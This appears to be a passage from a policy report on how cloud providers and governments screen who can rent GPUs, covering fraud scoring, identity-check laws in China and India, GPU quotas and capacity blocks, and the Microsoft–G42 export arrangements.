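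The most recent large figures come from Microsoft and cover all its services, including free email. Microsoft (2026) reports blocking 1.6 million attempts to create fake accounts every hour, and $4 billion worth of fraud schemes in the year to April 2025. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft software, cites 15.9 billion requests to create accounts in the first half of 2025, more than 90% of them from bots. That is about 3.3 million bot requests an hour, twice the number Microsoft reports blocking. The two figures may cover different periods or count attempts differently, so the gap doesn't prove that half the bots succeed in creating accounts. Neither figure separates out attempts to open Azure accounts or get access to GPUs.

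### How providers score risk

A provider can't have a person review every application, so software estimates how likely each one is to be fraudulent. It can use the device, the IP address, the country where the card was issued, and how many accounts were recently opened with the same phone number, card or device.

Google Cloud reveals some of its signals in its advice to people whose sign-up has failed. It tells them to turn off any VPN (a service that hides a user's location by routing traffic through another network), try a private browsing window, check that their name and address match the bank's records, and pay any overdue Google bills. Prepaid cards, virtual cards and some unverified business cards may fail.

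Providers don't publish their formulas. One simple method starts with the odds that any applicant is a fraudster and multiplies them once for each warning sign:

odds of fraud = starting odds × weight of first signal × weight of second signal × ...

A signal's weight is how many times more common it is among fraudsters than among honest customers. Suppose 2% of applicants are fraudsters, so the starting odds of fraud are 1 to 49. If VPNs are three times as common among fraudsters, and foreign cards four times, an applicant with both has odds of 12 to 49, or about a 20% chance of being a fraudster. Now suppose the same device has opened several other accounts in the past hour, which is 20 times as common among fraudsters. The odds rise to 240 to 49, or an 83% chance.

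These numbers are invented, and the method wrongly treats the signals as independent. Someone studying abroad may well have both a foreign card and a VPN, so counting both in full exaggerates the risk. A better model would learn from past accounts how signals occur together, although it would still have little data on groups of customers the provider has rarely accepted.

The provider then has to choose a cutoff for the score. Suppose a fraudster would cost the provider $300 in free credit, while an honest customer would eventually bring in $50 of profit. Accepting an applicant loses money on average if the chance of fraud is above 50 ÷ (50 + 300), or about 14%. The provider would therefore reject the applicant with a 20% chance of fraud, even though four out of five such applicants are honest. If the free credit were only $20, the cutoff would rise to about 71% and the provider would accept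 the same applicant.

So a provider that limits what new accounts can do has less reason to refuse people. There are four usual outcomes:

- **Accept.** The account opens within minutes, as most do at AWS.
- **Limit.** The account opens with less capacity than normal. In *Account Verification issue with new accounts joined under existing AWS Organization*, a customer complained that AWS withheld its default limits from new accounts until it had verified them. The customer couldn't set up even one content-delivery service.
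- **Hold for review.** The provider delays activation and may ask for documents.
- **Refuse.** The applicant may see little more than Microsoft's "You are not eligible for an Azure subscription" or an error code. The forum user yui_honey, in *Regarding the $300 registration fee for free use of Google Cloud*, got the code OR_BACR2_44 and asked strangers what to do about it.

Vague messages are in keeping with providers' secrecy about their screening, but they leave an honest applicant with no idea what to fix.

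### Where the law requires identity checks

Article 26 of China's cybersecurity law requires network operators to obtain users' true identity information and to withhold service from anyone who doesn't provide it, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) from Georgetown University's CSET. The article names internet access, domain registration, phone service, publishing and messaging. It doesn't name cloud rental, but its list is open-ended, and Alibaba Cloud's *Step 1* tells customers on its Chinese site that the law requires verification before they can add money or buy anything. Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 increased the fines for breaking cybersecurity duties, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

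On Alibaba's Chinese site, an individual can verify their identity by scanning a code with the payment app Alipay and authorizing it to share information. A company enters its name or registration number, or uploads its business license. Its legal representative, the person registered to act for it, then scans a code and completes a face scan. This process checks both that the company exists and that the applicant has the right to act for it, which an ordinary AWS sign-up outside India doesn't attempt. A customer can still open more than one account, since a single phone number can register six.

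The requirement depends partly on where the servers are. Alibaba Cloud's *Account Center* says that customers of its international site must submit a passport, driver's license or business document to use certain services in mainland China, and that the review takes about three business days. For servers elsewhere, Alibaba Cloud lets customers buy once they have entered their payment details. Huawei Cloud's *Why Do I Need to Authenticate My Account?* likewise says that customers outside the mainland need real-name authentication to use services inside it. A foreign company renting a server in Singapore from Alibaba may therefore face checks not much stricter than those at AWS.

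China may soon also require repeated checks. A July 2026 draft regulation would make internet services carry out "dynamic verification" of users' account information, according to Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*.

In April 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued rules that explicitly cover cloud providers. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require them to keep each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers. Providers must also record the customer's purpose, its "ownership pattern," the dates of hire and the IP addresses it used, and keep all this for at least five years after the customer leaves. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) later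 gave providers until September 25 of that year to set up the validation.

AWS applies the Indian identity check to customers who enter an Indian contact or billing address. Customers select a purpose for the account and an ownership type, and companies also name a director or another senior manager. Individuals can use a tax card, voter ID or driving license, while businesses can use a tax card or certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and the name matches, and it blocks access to its services until the customer passes. The published steps include no selfie or face scan, so they provide stronger evidence that the named person exists than that the applicant is that person.

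AWS also has to rely on what the customer enters when it uses the address to decide whom to check. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a similar objection to the US proposal to verify foreign customers, arguing that a provider can't be confident someone is not foreign unless it verifies everybody.

E2E Networks, an Indian company that rents out GPUs, follows the same directions differently. According to *Customer validation*, it asks most Indian customers for their Aadhaar number, the national identity number, and a code sent to the phone linked with it. They can instead submit another ID and a selfie. Foreign customers need a photo ID and a selfie. An Indian organization with a tax registration can skip these checks by making a payment of any size, without submitting company documents. One validation covers the whole account, including people the owner later invites who have no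 E2E login of their own.

E2E therefore does more than AWS to link most individual applicants to their documents, but less to check companies. Neither procedure includes a list of shareholders, although the directions call for the customer's ownership pattern. E2E does ask whether the customer or its parent company is registered in a country restricted by US export laws, and a customer who answers no can continue.

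| Provider | Documents before first purchase | Payment | Free credit or trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Usually none; ID or company document in India | Valid payment method | Free use of some services |
| Microsoft Azure | None in the standard steps | Credit or debit card; no prepaid or virtual cards | $200 for 30 days |
| Google Cloud | Usually none | Card or other method; prepaid and virtual cards may fail | $300 for 90 days |
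| Alibaba Cloud, Chinese site | Identity check for all customers | Payment method or money added in advance | Not part of the sign-up steps |
| Alibaba Cloud, international site | For certain services in mainland China | Payment details required | Trials of most products |
| E2E Networks | Aadhaar code, or ID and selfie; some companies exempt | Prepaid balance; no card needed | 2,000 rupees or $20, once per phone number |

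The AWS, Microsoft and Google sign-up guides don't mention cryptocurrency as a way to pay.

### Forged documents and invented people

AI has made false identities easier to produce. Fraud teams call an identity "synthetic" when it mixes real details, such as a genuine ID number, with made-up ones. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) describes scammers who create fake profiles on job sites with stolen credentials and use AI to write job postings and emails. This example concerns job seekers rather than cloud customers, so it doesn't show how often people use false identities to sign up for cloud services.

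Some document checks should be harder to defeat than others. Looking only at a picture of an ID relies on forgeries being hard to make. Looking up the ID number in a government register exposes an invented person but not a stolen identity. Matching a selfie to an uploaded ID helps against a thief who has only the document, but both images come from the applicant, and AI could generate a matching pair. Sending a code to a phone already linked to a national ID avoids that problem because the applicant doesn't supply the link, but it can still fail if a criminal controls the phone.

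### A shell company and a student

Suppose someone registers a company with no real business, opens a bank account for it and rents servers with the company's card. The provider could confirm that the card works, that the company exists and that the applicant has authority to act for it, and still not know who is behind the company or what the servers are for.

Asking for more paperwork may not do much to stop fraud. In *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, a forum user from outside the United States who owned a US company listed what AWS wanted before it would lift a hold. The list included the company's registration, address, phone number, website and bank information, along with a tax form and a description of the business, but not the owners' names. A well-prepared shell company could supply all of this, while the user, who seemed honest, was struggling to work out which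 tax form AWS meant.

In 2021, Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, used two companies, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, to open numerous accounts with two large cloud providers. The providers asked him questions, and he told one of them that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*). The training company did not exist, and Parks used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

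*Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024) alleges that Parks also persuaded the providers to let him pay later. Requiring payment in advance would have limited their losses even if they had believed everything he said about the students. Prepayment would do little against a shell company renting GPUs for a restricted buyer, because such a company would have no reason to leave its bills unpaid.

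Identity checks can also block legitimate customers, such as a student in India whose only identity document is an Aadhaar card. *Unable to Complete AWS Customer Verification* describes a customer in this position who found that AWS's form had no option for Aadhaar. E2E would accept the same Aadhaar number within minutes. The student could apply for a tax card and try AWS again, but a fraudster with a stolen tax card might already have passed AWS's check.

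Payment checks can fail too. A student may have only a prepaid card, or may borrow a parent's card with a different name on it. In March 2026, *Unable to complete Azure free account signup* reported that Microsoft's card check had failed for a customer in India, with a message attributing the problem to the bank. *Improve Billing Verification and Support for New Firebase Users* describes a customer whose Korean phone number no longer worked, who couldn't receive a bank's code and lost access to a Google project after several attempts. Another Google customer, shreyasgcptrial, submitted card details and a government ID, but Google rejected the payment method without giving an exact reason.

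These posts show that apparently honest people get stuck, but not how many. People who get in have no reason to write, and some who complain may be fraudsters. Providers can't easily measure how often they refuse honest customers either, because a refused customer never gets the chance to pay a bill. They could estimate this by admitting a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, with tight spending limits, and counting how many turn out to be honest.

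Some students can open an Azure account with a university or school email address instead of a card, according to *Can I create Azure free account without credit card*. The school has already done part of the identity check for Microsoft by enrolling the student. People teaching themselves, and students whose school doesn't give them an email address, still need a working card.

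## Quotas and capacity allocation as a limit on who gets GPUs

At the largest clouds, a customer who has verified a card and a phone number usually still can't rent a GPU. New accounts typically start with a GPU quota of zero, and the customer has to ask the provider to raise it. A quota is a ceiling that the provider sets on how much of a resource an account may use at once. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that a request to start a machine fails if it would take the account over its ceiling for that region. (EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines.)

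Quota doesn't guarantee that machines are available. Google Cloud warns that customers with unused quota can't create a machine if the region has run out. Quota also doesn't mean that the law and the contract allow the customer to use the service. A company on the Entity List could have a large AWS quota and still be in breach of the AWS customer agreement.

AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* states that quotas are meant to keep resources available and stop customers from accidentally starting more than they need. It doesn't mention fraud, but low quotas on new accounts also limit how much a thief with a stolen card can cost the provider.

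### Starting at zero

AWS measures these quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs), even for GPU machines. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of five vCPUs for standard machines. The default is zero for the P and G families, which carry GPUs, and for the Trn family, which uses Amazon's own AI chips. A server with eight Nvidia H100s has 192 vCPUs, so a customer needs a quota of at least 192 to start one. AWS says new or little-used accounts may get less than the default.

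In each Azure region, Microsoft limits both an account's total vCPUs and its vCPUs in each machine family. Pranav (2024) tried to start an A100 machine that needed 24 vCPUs and got a message that "0 vCPUs (of 0)" remained. According to a reply on Microsoft's forum, the default limit for GPU families is zero.

Google Cloud sets quotas on the number of GPUs, with one for each GPU model in each region and a global quota for all models. Starting quotas vary by project, but customers often report zero. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer wanted one small GPU to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model and expected it to cost $35 to $140 a month, but the range given on the request form was "between 0 and 0."

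| Provider | GPU quota for a new account | What the quota counts | How long an increase takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0 | vCPUs, by machine family and region | Small increases are usually automatic; others may take a couple of days or longer |
| Microsoft Azure | 0 | vCPUs, by machine family and region, within a regional total | Forum advice is to ask one to three months ahead |
| Google Cloud | Often 0, by customers' accounts | GPUs, by model and region, within a global total | Varies; some refusals are automatic |

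### Asking for more

To request a quota increase at AWS, a customer chooses a region and a quota and enters a new number. The published steps don't include a question about what the machines are for. AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* says that smaller increases usually go through automatically and larger ones go to the support team, which can approve, refuse or partly approve them. Customers can also turn on "Notify and Auto-Adjust," which requests an increase whenever the account's usage passes a set level, without opening a support case.

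Google also considers past use. Majed, a forum user, found the request button disabled, with a message that began "Based on your service usage history, you are not eligible for quota increase" and referred Majed to the sales team. Someone replied that Google bills customers at the end of the month, after they have used the machines, which helps explain why it would care about their history. But according to miend, in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, Google automatically refused a customer with a long billing history, and the sales team said it couldn't help because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organization.

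Microsoft also restricts GPU access by account type. A Microsoft moderator told Kumar (2025, *Increased Quota Request*) that trial and student accounts can't use A100 machines. According to a reply to Onyango, startups using Microsoft's free credits may need a "GPU Startup" label before they can request GPUs, and must submit a short description of their work to get it. Of these procedures, this one comes closest to requiring customers to state their purpose, but nothing in the reply suggests that anyone verifies the description.

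Azure customers' requests for GPU quota can also fail because of the region they choose. In a thread started by Vo (2026), a Microsoft moderator advised first checking whether the region offered the chip. A reply in *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* blamed high demand for AI and suggested trying other regions. A refusal may have nothing to do with the customer, so outsiders can't use refusals to measure how strictly Microsoft screens people.

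### Other ways to get a large number of GPUs

Customers who need many GPUs for a few weeks can book them in advance, through what AWS calls Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, the customer chooses a machine type, a number of servers and a range of dates, and AWS offers a slot at a price that depends on supply and demand. A block can hold up to 64 servers and last up to 182 days. *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks* says that AWS confirms the purchase immediately and schedules the block once the payment clears. AWS charges the full price up front, within 12 hours, and *Capacity Blocks for ML* says that customers cannot cancel.

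Capacity Blocks don't count toward the ordinary GPU quota, but they have a separate one. AWS Fundamentals, a third-party site that republishes AWS's limits, lists the default as zero for every chip, so a new customer has to request at least one increase before booking. Classmethod's *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024), a Japanese support note, explains that AWS counts this quota in vCPUs too, so ten H100 servers need 1,920.

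Committed-spend contracts offer lower prices in return for a promise to spend a minimum amount, often over one to three years. AWS's standard version, a Savings Plan, doesn't reserve any machines. Customers can reserve machines separately without a long-term contract, but they pay the full on-demand rate, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads*, a repost of an AWS article. AWS directs customers who want to reserve servers with Nvidia's B300 chips this way to their account managers, according to its *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). The biggest customers negotiate for whole clusters with a sales team.

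| Route | What the customer does | What the provider is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand machines with a higher quota | Names a region, machine type and number | The scale of the work, and sometimes a short description |
| Reserved block | Pays for the whole booking in advance | Exact size and dates, and that someone has the money |
| Committed-spend contract | Promises a minimum spend | Expected use over several years, and the credit of the company that signs |
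| Negotiated cluster | Discusses hardware, dates and terms with sales staff | Company, signatories, finances, technical needs and often a stated purpose |
| Prepaid balance | Deposits money before using anything | That the payment cleared |

The account that buys a capacity block may not be the one that uses it. Since February 2026, customers have been able to buy a block and let other AWS accounts run machines in it, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026).

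### How much training fits in the largest block

The earlier formula for the startup's eight GPUs gave a maximum, because it assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. In practice they spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilization, the share of peak speed that a job achieves, corrects for this:

training operations = number of GPUs × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

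When AWS first offered Capacity Blocks, the largest was 64 H100 servers for 14 days, according to AWS. That is 512 GPUs for about 1.2 million seconds. Each GPU has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and we assume it averages 40% of that, a reasonable figure for a well-run large job. The GPUs would then perform 512 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.2 million, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, 10²⁶, was about 400 times higher.

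Blocks can now last 13 times as long, and a B300 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Together, these increase the result about 29-fold. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists eight B300s per server, so the number of GPUs stays the same. A customer can also hold several blocks at once, totaling up to 256 servers.

| Booking | GPUs | Days | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
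|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 H100 servers, original limit | 512 | 14 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.25% |
| 64 H100 servers, current limit | 512 | 182 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| 64 B300 servers | 512 | 182 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| 256 B300 servers in several blocks | 2,048 | 182 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 29% |

To reach 10²⁶ operations in 182 days, a customer would need about 7,100 B300s, three and a half times the limit. The last row also assumes that the blocks work together as well as a single cluster, which AWS doesn't promise, and that 64-server blocks are available, which isn't true for every chip and region.

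The result depends heavily on the number format. B300s run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise the last row to 5.8 × 10²⁵. In 4-bit arithmetic they run about six times as fast, which would raise it to 1.7 × 10²⁶ and, in theory, put the same booking over the threshold. A real training run would do some of its work in slower formats and probably achieve lower utilization, so it might still fall short. But the executive order counted operations without adjusting for precision, and a limit that looked very safe in 2023 no longer does. The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses a different measure, based on aggregate computing power.

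Money is a bigger obstacle than the server limit for most customers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the B300 at $14.04 per GPU per hour. At that rate, one block of 64 servers for 182 days costs about $31 million, and 256 servers cost about $126 million, all payable in advance. For the smaller booking, the customer would also need to raise its block quota from zero to 12,288 vCPUs. AWS would probably look closely at that request, even though the booking doesn't require a negotiated contract.

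### Do quotas control who gets GPUs?

Quotas and capacity allocation limit, to some extent, who can get GPUs for very large training runs. Someone who opens an account with a stolen card can't start training a frontier model the same day, because a customer who needs 10,000 linked GPUs has to negotiate a contract and pay tens or hundreds of millions of dollars through a bank. The provider therefore deals with a legal entity and the people who represent it. A regulator that wanted to know who trains the largest models could build on this process without checking every hobbyist.

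But a named company isn't necessarily the real user, and a quota team has little reason to object to a shell company that pays on time. Providers mostly use quotas to limit losses and ration machines. They rely on evidence such as payment history, past use and account type, which shows whether a customer is likely to pay and how much it might use but gives little indication of what it intends to do. A well-funded company with a harmful project might therefore get hundreds of GPUs, even though the customer with the harmless text-to-speech project couldn't get one.

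Customers can also split their work to get around a quota. AWS applies its 256-server limit to all the accounts in an organization together, but someone could register several companies or use several providers. Splitting would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between clusters are much slower than those inside one. It would be easy for work that divides into independent pieces, such as running many copies of a finished model. A thief who takes over an established account doesn't need to split anything, since the account already has a quota.

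Many harmful uses need far fewer GPUs than any of these limits allow. A single eight-GPU server is enough to run many freely available models or to retrain one so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A criminal who wants a model to write phishing emails needs even less. Waiting for quota may delay such a customer by days, or by months where GPUs are scarce, but the provider still doesn't learn what the server is for. Quotas were designed for other purposes, and they offer some protection against secret frontier training but almost none against small-scale misuse.

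### Who gets served when GPUs are scarce

During 2025 and 2026, the supply of machines often limited customers more than their quotas did. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that shortages of memory and chip packaging were affecting companies' access to GPUs and the prices clouds charged. By October, rival companies were forming alliances and executives were stepping in personally to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026). Nvidia's decisions about which clouds get new chips first also affect where customers can find them.

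When GPUs are scarce, customers who can pay early and commit to large amounts have an advantage. In January 2026, AWS raised the price of Capacity Blocks by about 15%. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that an eight-GPU H200 server went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, and that the buyers of these blocks are mostly large organizations. InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who called the blocks "really the only way you can even use these instance types," because on-demand machines were so rarely free that a higher on-demand quota would have helped that user very little.

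Smaller customers have turned to other suppliers. *GPU cloud for small businesses* (Faye, 2026) describes Comet Cloud, which offers dedicated clusters to small businesses that it thinks the hyperscalers overlook, though Comet Cloud also uses this view of the market to sell its service. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that startups that rent and resell cloud GPUs also had trouble finding enough, and that some had begun buying their own chips.

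The shortage wasn't equally severe everywhere. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, found that some of CoreWeave's customers cared more about getting extra machines at short notice than about the supply of chips. In early December, The Information reported in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that brokers saw AI startups trying to offload rented servers. Faisal (2026), summarizing that report in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, writes that one of these startups was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month and that prices for multi-year rentals were falling.

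A surplus could make GPUs easier to get for customers whom the large clouds turned away. It could also weaken any screening done for the original contract, because the cloud provider negotiated with the startup and may know nothing about the company that takes over the startup's machines.

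## Negotiated checks on the largest customers: Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf data centers

Enterprise due diligence is a provider's investigation of a customer before signing a large contract. Automated sign-up checks usually take minutes, but lawyers, credit analysts and engineers may spend months vetting one company for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The provider can refuse to sign until the company answers questions about its owners, finances, security and intended use. If the chips are going abroad, a government may also have to approve the export.

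The best-documented example is Microsoft's partnership with Group 42 (G42), an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 buys Microsoft's cloud services, builds data centers for Microsoft through its subsidiary Khazna, and sells computing to its own customers. Microsoft also owns part of G42. The US government has used G42's need for American chips to obtain promises about its ties to China, its security and its customers.

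### The steps in a large contract

Providers don't publish their procedures for large contracts, but the usual steps can be inferred from what they have at stake. The provider establishes which company will sign and whether the negotiator has authority to bind it. It screens the company, its directors and its owners, up to the ultimate parent.

For advanced chips, where a customer's parent company is headquartered can matter as much as the parent's name. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists warning signs from BIS's May 2025 guidance. They include a customer that won't disclose where its ultimate parent is based, and a cloud company that can't affirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

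Credit analysts then review the customer's financial accounts, because the provider may have to buy thousands of chips before the customer pays. The provider may ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company. Meanwhile, engineers agree on the number of chips, the power supply and the delivery dates, and these details also show whether the customer's plan makes sense. A buyer whose building lacks the power to run the chips may intend to send them somewhere else. BIS tells exporters to check for this, and to examine data centers above 10 megawatts more closely.

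The two sides also negotiate who may enter the building, who may log in, what records the operator keeps and who may audit them. If the chips need an export license, Morgan Lewis advises specifying in the contract who must supply the information for the application. Some customers in China may be legally unable to sign a clause accepting that US export law applies to them, so the firm suggests that they promise to share accurate information instead.

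A customer's signed certificate doesn't fully protect a provider that ignores evidence against it, because awareness that a violation is highly probable can count as knowledge of it. In July 2025, BIS settled a case on this basis for $140 million.

### Why Washington worried about G42

G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Fortune (2024). G42 used to own stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), US intelligence agencies received an allegation in 2022 that G42 had given technology to the Chinese company Huawei and that China's military later used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

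White House officials reportedly raised their concerns with the sheikh in June 2023, according to the Washington Institute. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List (Select Committee, 2024). He alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with companies that supported China's military, and that G42 dealt with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI. A listing could have cut G42 off from the American chips it wanted, so the company had a strong reason to cooperate.

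G42 had already started to cut its Chinese ties. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by researchers who visited the country in late 2024, is the fullest public account. A G42 representative told them that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese firms in November 2023. It had also scrapped Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, that it valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had watched G42 remove Huawei equipment.

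The sale of the Chinese stakes is less convincing than the removal of the hardware. CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that the stakes went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. An ownership check on G42 would show that it no longer held the stakes, even though Sheikh Tahnoon still oversaw them. Khazna had a similar problem. The state telecom company e& owned 40% of Khazna as of 2021, and in February 2024 e& agreed to work with Huawei on e&'s own infrastructure, including data centers.

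### What Microsoft and G42 agreed

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had helped broker the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024), and Microsoft stood to recover much of its investment as G42 paid for cloud services. The board seat gave Microsoft more insight into G42's plans than an ordinary supplier would have, but Microsoft would also profit from the growth of the customer it was checking.

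Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Despite its name, no government was a party to it. Each company gave assurances to its home government. According to Microsoft, the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and know-your-customer practices.

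In a Reuters interview published by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), Microsoft executives said G42 would find out who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries, without relying on UAE courts.

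G42 also showed CSIS documents listing its security measures, which include more than 100 controls from a US government standard, inspections, a duty to notify BIS of violations, and closer checks on customers who train frontier models. CSIS cites reporting by Semafor that US defense contractors audit the data centers Microsoft operates. According to the same reporting, the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

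The companies planned the deal in two phases. The second would cover the most sensitive technology, including advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Smith said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault," a separate part of the data center with restricted physical access.

### Objections in Congress

Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), complained in May 2024 that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing. In July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to the White House that the second phase would need much stronger safeguards. They asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese state before any technology was transferred. They also noted that the UAE's president had recently traveled to Beijing and reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

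In June, White House official Tarun Chhabra had told Fortune that offering Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei was "generally a positive development." Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and had changed it in response. That partly answers McCaul's complaint, but Microsoft doesn't identify the changes.

The companies also argued that Chinese suppliers would take the business if Americans didn't. Microsoft officials told CSIS that American cloud systems would "lock" the UAE into US technology because switching is expensive. The researchers doubted this, since G42 already uses chips from several suppliers and can afford to hire engineers to help it switch. UAE officials told the researchers that their country had to separate from China on AI, even though it wanted to keep trading with China in general.

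### The chip licenses

In September 2024, the Commerce Department approved chips for a data center that Microsoft operates in the UAE, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries, anyone working for an organization headquartered in China, and people on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions. The license also banned training models for people from arms-embargoed countries. Microsoft could meet that condition only by knowing who its customers were, which went beyond physically securing the chips.

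In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI. G42 is leading construction of a campus in the UAE with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI will be the main tenant of the first one-gigawatt section, called Stargate UAE, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Microsoft received further licenses that September. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that President Trump had said the most advanced chips wouldn't leave the United States. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive said the approval might lead to one for G42 itself. Later in November, the Commerce Department approved sales both to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government.

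| Approval | Recipient | Chips | Conditions the government or company has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Security conditions, without details |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equal to 60,400 A100s, supplied as GB300s | "Stringent" safeguards, without details |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements, without details |
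| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Same wording as for G42 |
| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | License-free | Must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or reapply |

Microsoft's 2025 figure is larger than G42's, but it is counted in A100s, a much older chip. The GPU in a GB300 is about seven times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If Microsoft based its figure on 16-bit speed, its 60,400 "A100s" are equivalent to about 8,400 of the newer GPUs, and G42's approval is about four times as large. At the 40% utilization used earlier for capacity blocks, 35,000 of the newer GPUs would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days.

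These approvals were small compared with what the companies wanted. Reuters, carried by KFGO, reported that Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times its approved number. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips would fill 7% of Stargate UAE.

### From licenses to an approved list

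In July 2026, BIS largely ended G42's need for licenses by adding it to a list of companies that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without one. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on July 10. UAE government agencies, Core42 and certain US-headquartered AI companies may also receive advanced chips there without a license. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* counts eight such American companies. Other companies in the UAE can apply, and BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record."

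G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. Morrison Foerster takes this to mean that they must move their headquarters to the United States. A move would give US authorities more legal power over G42, but it wouldn't by itself change who owns the company or who rents its machines. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain gained nothing from it.

In the preamble to the rule, BIS doesn't mention the security and reporting requirements it attached to G42's chips eight months earlier. G42 says it will maintain "rigorous safeguards." It keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it says has restricted access, staff screening, continuous logging and separation from other systems. In a release on Medianet (2025), G42 wrote that this environment was approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

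G42 has also announced plans to verify the location of its chips and track their use cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented," according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But the announcement of a plan isn't evidence that the system works.

### What outsiders can verify

| Term | How outsiders know about it |
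|---|---|
| Investment, board seat and subjects of the assurance agreement | Microsoft published them |
| Chip numbers and G42's deadline to become a US company | Microsoft and the US government published them |
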